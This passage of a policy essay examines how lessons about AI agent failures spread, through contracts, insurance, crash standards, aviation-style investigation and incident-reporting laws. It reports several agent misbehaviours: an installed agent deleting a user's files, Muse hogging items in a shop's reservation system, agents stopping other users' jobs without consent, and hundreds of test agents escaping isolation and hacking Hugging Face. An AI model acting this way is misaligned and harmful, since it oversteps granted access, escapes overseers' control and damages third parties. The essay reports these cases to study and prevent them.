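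Meta planned to release a version of Muse by the end of 2026 that encrypts the user's data and conversations with a key only the user holds. This would improve privacy for people who give an agent access to their email. But Meta could no longer search those users' logs for failures, so it would depend entirely on what they chose to report. A company that buys an agent can also keep its data from the vendor, but its own staff can still read the logs.

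Purchase protection covers only part of what can go wrong. The payment service behind Muse covers lost and damaged items and offers free returns on eligible purchases, which would help if Muse bought the wrong coat but not if it gave away the customer's address. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the legal protections for purchases by AI agents as murky. One likely difficulty is showing that a particular purchase was unauthorised when the customer had given the agent permission to buy things.

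### Agents that people install themselves

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people install and run on their own computers, with no company operating it. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her email, and it deleted files from her Mac. Axios reported that her account went viral. One case cannot show how often such agents fail, but it suggests that working at an AI company is not enough to prevent such a loss.

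Muse would be less likely to cause this kind of damage, because it works on a separate machine in Meta's cloud. It could still delete files in an online storage account if the user had connected one and allowed changes. Users who install an agent themselves have to set up any such separation. The agent's programmers can publish a fix, but each user has to install it. Only the user can stop the agent, unless it relies on a model in an AI company's data centre.

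This complicates the case for letting companies adopt agents first. If Meta and OpenAI had sold their agents only to companies, some of the keenest consumers would probably have installed something like OpenClaw instead, and lost Sentinel, the central monitoring and the automatic corrections. An operator-first rule could therefore push some people towards less safe agents, much as the logging mandate may have led some truckers to drive faster. How many would switch is unknown, but installing such an agent takes more skill and effort than downloading an app, so most of Muse's 10 million users might have gone without one.

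Other businesses can impose some control from outside. Resy, a restaurant booking service, has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. The rule applies to any agent that Resy can detect, whoever made it, but it bans careful agents along with careless ones.

### When everyone has a separate agent

Some failures may appear only when many people's agents compete for the same resource. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested this in 77 simulated scenarios with five AI models, though not every model was used in every setting. In each scenario, several users made competing requests for a shared resource, such as a clinic's calendar. The researchers compared a single agent serving all the users with a team in which each user had a separate agent. They usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario.

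Groups did worse with separate agents in all four settings, even when the agents could message each other. The table shows the results for two Claude models in three of the settings.

| Shared resource | What the score measures | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that could communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | Opus 5: 64%; Sonnet 5: 32% | Opus 5: 30%; Sonnet 5: 12% |
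| Queue for adding code before a deadline | Value of the code added, as a share of the best possible | Opus 5: 92%; Sonnet 5: 93% | Opus 5: 81%; Sonnet 5: 78% |
| Clinic's full calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | Opus 5: 84%; Sonnet 5: 74% | Opus 5: 71%; Sonnet 5: 65% |

In the fourth setting, which is the most like Muse and Dots, personal assistants arranged a shared food order, restaurant reservation or trip, and one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did.

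Timing seems to explain much of that difference. The request almost always went to the agent that placed the order, but in many runs it arrived after the order had been placed. The researchers then reran failed cases and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73 per cent of these reruns, compared with 46 per cent without the block. For Sonnet 5 the figures were 62 and 30 per cent.

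In the computing scenarios, the problem was often that agents did nothing. With four Sonnet 5 agents, 66 per cent of them took some action, but with 16 only 10 per cent did. Some other models had the opposite fault. Agents running on the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between four and seven times per run, on average, while Opus 5 agents never did. (Another AI model judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's.)

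These results matter for the choice between operators and consumers because consumer deployment gives each person a separate agent. A clinic that ran one booking agent for all its patients could weigh their needs against each other. If each patient sends their own agent, a patient who misses out may learn only that there was no appointment, and there may be no obvious error in any user's log.

Something similar has already happened in a test on a real website. The RealReal, which sells luxury goods, lets a shopper reserve an item for 20 minutes. Radar Digital's *Meta AI agent reserves luxury products for hours* (2026) describes an experiment by The Verge in which Muse kept renewing its reservations on ten one-of-a-kind items for hours without buying any. Other shoppers could not buy the items during that time, and Muse's user lost nothing.

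A simulation cannot settle the question, however. Paliskara and colleagues designed their scenarios so that users' requests would conflict, and nobody knows how often real agents meet under such conditions. They also scored results for the group, but a person may reasonably want an agent that works only for them, even if the group does slightly worse. Rival bidders at an auction, for example, would not want to share one. Two of the four settings were workplaces, and companies also give employees separate agents, so comparing one agent with many does not show how companies differ from consumers.

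The remedies also let everyone keep their agent. In the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from relatives raised the success rate of separate agents to 95 per cent with Opus 5 and 92 per cent with Sonnet 5, well above the single agent's results. The checkout block was built into the ordering system, so it did not depend on how careful each user was.

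A clinic, shop or delivery company could add such checks to its own booking system, whoever supplied its customers' agents. Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard for how consumers' agents deal with businesses' agents, and the standard could include these checks. A large clinic could test whether a check works outside a simulation by using it on randomly chosen days and comparing how many urgent patients miss their deadline with and without it.

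## How operators' experience becomes rules for others

When a clinic finds that a check on patients' booking agents works, other clinics benefit only if they hear about it and have a reason to copy it. Contracts, default settings, insurance conditions, technical standards and laws can each provide that reason, but they differ in how quickly they work and whom they reach.

### Contracts and default settings

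A contract can make a safety practice a condition of doing business. For example, organisations that want Anthropic's cybersecurity tools have to let the company keep their data so that it can watch for misuse. Customers can also make demands of their suppliers, but a large bank can probably get a clause that a five-person shop can't, and consumers have to accept whatever terms the developer offers.

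Default settings reach consumers. People who bought OpenAI's Dots, for example, got monitoring based on the company's internal system without having to know about it. This is probably the quickest route and depends least on the user's skill, but it reaches only the users of one company's product. When OpenAI corrected the policy on when Dots should ask for confirmation, Muse's users benefited only if Meta had found the same weakness or read OpenAI's account of it.

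### Insurance conditions

An insurer receives claims from many clients, so it can turn one client's loss into a requirement for the next. Fortune (2025) reported the launch of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which raised $15 million to combine insurance, audits and certification for AI agents. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents to businesses, has since obtained insurance for its agents' actions by earning AIUC's certificate, AIUC-1. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 categories of risk.

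The tests imitate documented failures of real AI systems. A company that has never suffered a particular failure therefore still has to show how its agent copes with it, which is how a lesson ought to spread. But the tests can't include failures that nobody reported. They also leave room for rare ones. An average category had about 417 tests, and an agent that passed all of them could still fail in as many as 1 in 140 similar cases, at 95 per cent confidence. (The tests are deliberately hard, so it would probably fail less often in ordinary calls.)

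Other insurers are still deciding what to cover. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that most cyber insurers were clarifying their existing policies rather than excluding AI. These policies are usually written for security breaches, such as a hacker getting in or an employee stealing data, but an agent can cause a loss while using access its owner deliberately gave it. Some insurers are also discussing exclusions for events in which one AI model causes losses at many organisations at once.

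Insurers that cover injuries and property damage seem keener to avoid the risk. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard generative AI exclusions from Verisk, whose policy wording many American insurers use. An insurance lawyer told Jergler that more insurers were asking state regulators to let them use these exclusions. *AI and Policy Wordings* (2026), by the law firm DAC Beachcroft, offers a specimen "absolute exclusion" for the London market. The paper's definition of AI covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it would probably include a bank's fraud filter as well as its agents.

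Whether insurers set conditions or exclude losses altogether matters a great deal for safety norms. If an insurer pays for deleted data only when the client kept a backup that its agent could not reach, the client learns a specific precaution and is covered for taking it. An exclusion leaves the client with the whole loss, which gives it a reason to be careful but no advice on how, and careful clients get no better terms than careless ones. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that insurers have been moving towards both explicit conditions and absolute exclusions. If exclusions become standard, insurers will have little reason to study how agents fail.

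### A standard for comparing crashes

In January 2024, experts from universities, insurers and the vehicle industry met in Washington to discuss how to compare automated cars' crash records with those of human drivers. Some of them then wrote the Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist, which has 15 recommendations. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) explains that crash counts and mileage must cover the same driving, and that researchers must account for the place, the type of road and the operating conditions. For example, a company could not divide its crashes on city streets by a mileage that included freeways.

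Waymo designed its published comparison to follow the checklist, which it says "is being developed into an international standard". The International Organization for Standardization lists an early working draft with the same purpose, *Road vehicles*. The draft contains recommended practices, so a company could ignore the finished document unless a regulator, an insurer or a customer required it. If NHTSA did, Tesla and others would have to produce the kind of mileage data that Waymo volunteers.

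The draft leaves out near misses and other events short of a crash, some of which ISO covers in separate documents. It could help the public judge whether one company's cars are safer than human drivers, but it would therefore be less useful to an engineer looking for the next failure.

Law is the only route that can reach companies that would never volunteer. But it can copy the wrong part of a practice, as when the logging mandate gave small carriers the same devices as large carriers but not the same kind of managers. Lawmakers have written few rules even for switching off an AI system. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty laws and other governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping an AI system, and none fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when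 the system may restart.

### Do companies learn from one another's failures?

Bauranov, who researched aviation safety before joining Boston Consulting Group, argues in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* that robotaxi companies do not learn from one another's crashes. Eight months after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier while turning. The barrier hooked onto the car, but the car still tried to pull over, pushing the barrier along and scraping five parked vehicles. Both cars moved after a collision when they should have stayed still. Bauranov adds that federal records show robotaxis continuing to move after hitting pedestrians, cyclists and pets.

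About five months before the Waymo crash, Cruise had published its engineers' findings, so Waymo could have read why Cruise's car moved. Perhaps Waymo studied the findings and didn't think of a barrier, or perhaps a different fault caused similar behaviour. Outsiders can't tell, because no authority required Waymo to check its cars for the problem.

Some of Bauranov's other evidence is weaker. Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses more than 20 times in one school year, but that is one company repeating its own mistake. Bauranov also gives counts without rates, so a fast-growing fleet could seem to be getting worse when it isn't. His preferred goal of "zero repeats" also ignores fleet size, and it depends on how broadly someone defines a repeat. Still, the barrier crash is a good example of a published lesson that did not prevent a similar failure elsewhere.

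### How aviation spreads a lesson

In 2009 Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Brazil. Agencies spent two years and an estimated $40 million searching the seabed for the fuselage. They found that ice had disabled the speed sensors, the autopilot had then disengaged, and the pilots had held the plane in a stall. Airbus replaced the sensors on all its A330s and A340s, and other manufacturers tested theirs in icy conditions. Aviation agencies required airline pilots around the world to train for high-altitude stalls, so even airlines that had never had such an accident had to change their training.

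Bauranov credits institutions, including independent investigation, that the United States built up over decades, usually after a disaster. The Department of Commerce once had to promote aviation as well as regulate it. After a crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting in 1935, political outcry led to a separate Air Safety Board. Its successor, the National Transportation Safety Board, has investigated more than 153,000 aviation accidents since 1967. Cruise, by contrast, chose and paid the firms that investigated its crash.

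Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have also been able to report near misses in confidence, without risking retribution, to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA does not employ or license airline pilots, so a pilot has less to fear from reporting a mistake to it. An engineer who has fallen for a fake job interview, as one did at Binance, would probably find it easier to report it through such a channel than to tell a manager.

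Near-miss reports are valuable because near misses are much more common than crashes. If a fault causes 200 near misses for every crash, and people report 5 per cent of the near misses, there is a 91 per cent chance that somebody will report the fault before it causes its first crash. An authority that collects only crash reports cannot learn of the fault until after that crash.

Someone also has to make companies act on what investigators find. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) identifies an unsafe condition, it issues an airworthiness directive, and each airline must show that it has dealt with the condition in its own fleet. NHTSA can order a recall of cars that share a defective design, but Bauranov points out that the agency has no equivalent power to make every robotaxi company check for the same dangerous behaviour.

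Bauranov would give NHTSA that power. The agency would also set common categories for incidents, collect reports of near misses and have independent experts publish analyses of the most serious cases. A directive after the Cruise crash might have required each company to prove that its cars stay still when a person or object may be caught underneath. Companies could comply without revealing any code. They would spend some money testing for faults their cars didn't have, but that cost seems reasonable because such a fault can cause a car to drag someone along a street.

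Sharing lessons faces practical obstacles. NHTSA lost a quarter of its staff in 2025, according to Bauranov. Waymo also provides more than 95 per cent of American robotaxi rides, so for now its rivals could learn much more from its reports than it could from theirs. In aviation, fatal accidents fell from about 10 per 100 million miles in the 1930s to 0.1 in the 1970s, but airlines also acquired jet engines, radar and better navigation over those decades, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from shared lessons.

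### Reporting failures of AI agents

Thousands of businesses may run agents on the same AI model, just as many airlines fly the same aircraft, whereas a robotaxi company usually runs its own software. A fault that one business discovers may therefore affect all the others, and a single report could protect them.

The closest thing so far to an aviation investigation followed a July 2026 incident that Perez describes. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. Of these, 700 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

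On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation. The two reports found that hundreds of agents had cooperated, correcting the initial account of a single system that strayed while pursuing its test objective. Other developers could learn much more from the corrected account, since a defence against one stray agent may not stop hundreds that cooperate. But AI has no standing accident board to investigate the next incident. By late August, according to Claims Journal, Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked companies. It is unclear whether OpenAI's disclosure prompted them to look for such incidents.

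For organisations that use AI, the most detailed duties are in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the rules for deployers of high-risk systems. Suppose a bank uses AI to screen job applicants, which the Act treats as high-risk. The bank must:

- assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee the system
- monitor it according to the provider's instructions, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months
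- tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use, if it has reason to think that the system poses a risk even when used as instructed
- report a serious incident immediately, to the provider first, and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an EU postponement took effect a week earlier. They will now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, education and essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that many of the technical standards companies need are still in development. Systems already on the market by those dates will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

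Even then, Article 26 will cover only part of the problem. An agent that handles refunds or edits code would usually not count as high-risk. Article 26 also doesn't require a deployer to warn other deployers. If the bank's report leads the provider to correct the system for everyone, other deployers benefit without being warned. But if the problem came from how the bank set up the system, other banks may never hear of it.

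American state laws put the duty to report incidents on developers. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these laws. California's SB 53 gives the developer of a highly capable model 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York has adopted California's definition of such an incident. The definition includes some events that have not yet harmed anyone, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. But it would not include the loss of PocketOS's database or Muse's disclosure of Matt Robb's address, because neither involved an injury or anything close to a catastrophe.

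Sidhu and colleagues found that the rules differ on what counts as an incident. The EU requires reports only of harm that has happened, while the AI Incident Database also accepts near misses. No widely used system collects near misses involving AI. If a company's spending limit stops an agent from paying a fraudster $75,000, the company has learned something other companies could use, but no one is required to share it with them.

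Sidhu and colleagues also cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. A reporting system that relied only on developers' monitors would have missed those. Yet little work has been done on helping members of the public report incidents, although people like Robb are often the only ones who know that something went wrong. The developer, a cloud provider and the business that uses the agent may also each see only some of the signs of a failure.

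The rules also don't settle how to count incidents. If one model deletes files at 50 companies, that could be one incident or 50. Counting it as one suits an engineer who wants to find the cause, while counting 50 suits an insurer who has to pay. Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting template to reduce such differences. They compared rules rather than outcomes, so they can't say how many repeated failures a better system would have prevented.

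### Where one organisation's rules stop working

A practice that works inside one company may fail when the company's agent interacts with someone else's. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework commissioned by the Australian government, divides this problem into three tiers. In the first, one organisation governs all the agents. In the second, several organisations' agents share an environment under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority.

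An online shop's refund agent could operate in three settings. If it deals only with the shop's own stock agent, the shop can set limits on both and switch both off. If the shop sells through a marketplace, the marketplace can require every seller's agent to identify itself, but the shop can't inspect a rival's agent. If customers send their personal agents to argue for refunds, the shop controls only its own agent.

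The framework is useful for deciding which lessons apply to other operators. A bank's experience with its internal agents mostly concerns the first tier, so it could help another bank but would be of little use to a shop negotiating with strangers' agents. Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations. They also do not directly analyse dealings between two consumers' agents, so the framework would not have covered Robb's sale if the buyer had also used an agent.

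### Who writes the rules

The organisations with the most experience are the obvious ones to write the rules, but even without bad intentions they may write rules that suit themselves. Suppose a regulator let a robotaxi company expand only after showing that its injury crash rate was statistically significantly lower than that of human drivers. On Waymo's figures, human drivers would have about 3.8 injury crashes in a million miles of the driving it does. A start-up that drove a million miles with only one such crash would have a rate almost three-quarters lower. But a fleet no safer than human drivers would have an 11 per cent chance of doing as well, so the start-up would fail the test. Waymo, with 271 million miles, would pass easily.

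Fixed costs have a similar effect. If a certificate for an AI agent cost $50,000 a year, a bank whose agent performed 10 million tasks a year would pay half a cent per task. A shop whose agent handled 1,000 refund requests a day would pay about 14 cents per request. Large organisations may also get credit for procedures they already have. Under Article 26, financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following existing financial rules on internal governance, which avoids duplication but does not help a small software company.

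Early aviation history shows that rules can favour an industry's larger members and still save lives. In 1923 stunt pilots in the United States had 179 accidents, which killed 85 people. The pilots opposed federal licences, while aircraft manufacturers wanted safety rules because frightened people would not buy airline tickets. Congress sided with the manufacturers in 1926. Bauranov reports that the accident rate in the 1930s was about a tenth of the rate in the 1920s. If a rule began in self-interest, that is a reason to examine it closely but not enough reason to reject it.

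Open standards and outside review make that examination easier. The RAVE checklist is public, so a small company or a critic can see what it requires and object. IIHS's *Researchers collaborate on best practices for automation research* (2024) notes that two of the insurers' researchers, Eric Teoh and David Kidd, helped write it. Insurers have reason to resist flattering methods that hide crashes, because they lose money if such methods are used.

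The same two researchers also produced the main outside check on Waymo's record, so the reviewers were less independent of the method than they could have been. But their estimate of Waymo's advantage in San Francisco was much smaller than Waymo's own, so working with the industry does not seem to have made them lenient. A regulator could add people who have less in common with the largest companies, such as an engineer from a start-up or someone who represents cyclists.

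Outside review does not reduce a small firm's costs. The EU has tried to reduce them directly. According to White & Case, small and medium-sized companies get simpler technical documents, proportionate quality management and lower penalties, but many of the substantive requirements remain. For agents, it might be better to place more of the burden on whoever can carry it at the lowest cost, such as the payment company that supplies a shop's refund software.

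### What companies would have to disclose

A list of incidents can't show whether a lesson has spread. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* describes incident reports as a way to notice problems, and studies that divide incidents by exposure as stronger evidence for comparisons. Suppose one company warns others that its agent deleted files it should have kept. Before the warning, the other companies' agents made the same mistake 30 times in 3 million tasks. Afterwards they made it 30 times in 12 million tasks, so the rate fell by 75 per cent even though the count stayed the same.

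The warning may still deserve little of the credit, because newer models make fewer mistakes of all kinds. If failures that the warning did not mention fell by 70 per cent over the same period, the warning could account for a further reduction of only about 17 per cent. To make this calculation, outsiders would need each company to disclose:

- the date it learned of the failure, from its own experience or from someone else's report
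- whether it tested its own agents for the same behaviour, and the result
- what it changed, when, and which of its customers received the change
- failures and near misses of that kind each month, with the number of tasks performed
- the same figures for failures that the warning did not cover

The dates would be the easiest to publish because they reveal no trade secrets. They would show whether most companies tested their agents within a month of a warning, which would mean the lesson had at least reached them, or only after suffering the same failure. An authority could collect the monthly figures in confidence and publish separate totals for large companies, small companies and consumer products, so that a fall in the large companies' figures could not hide the lack of one elsewhere.
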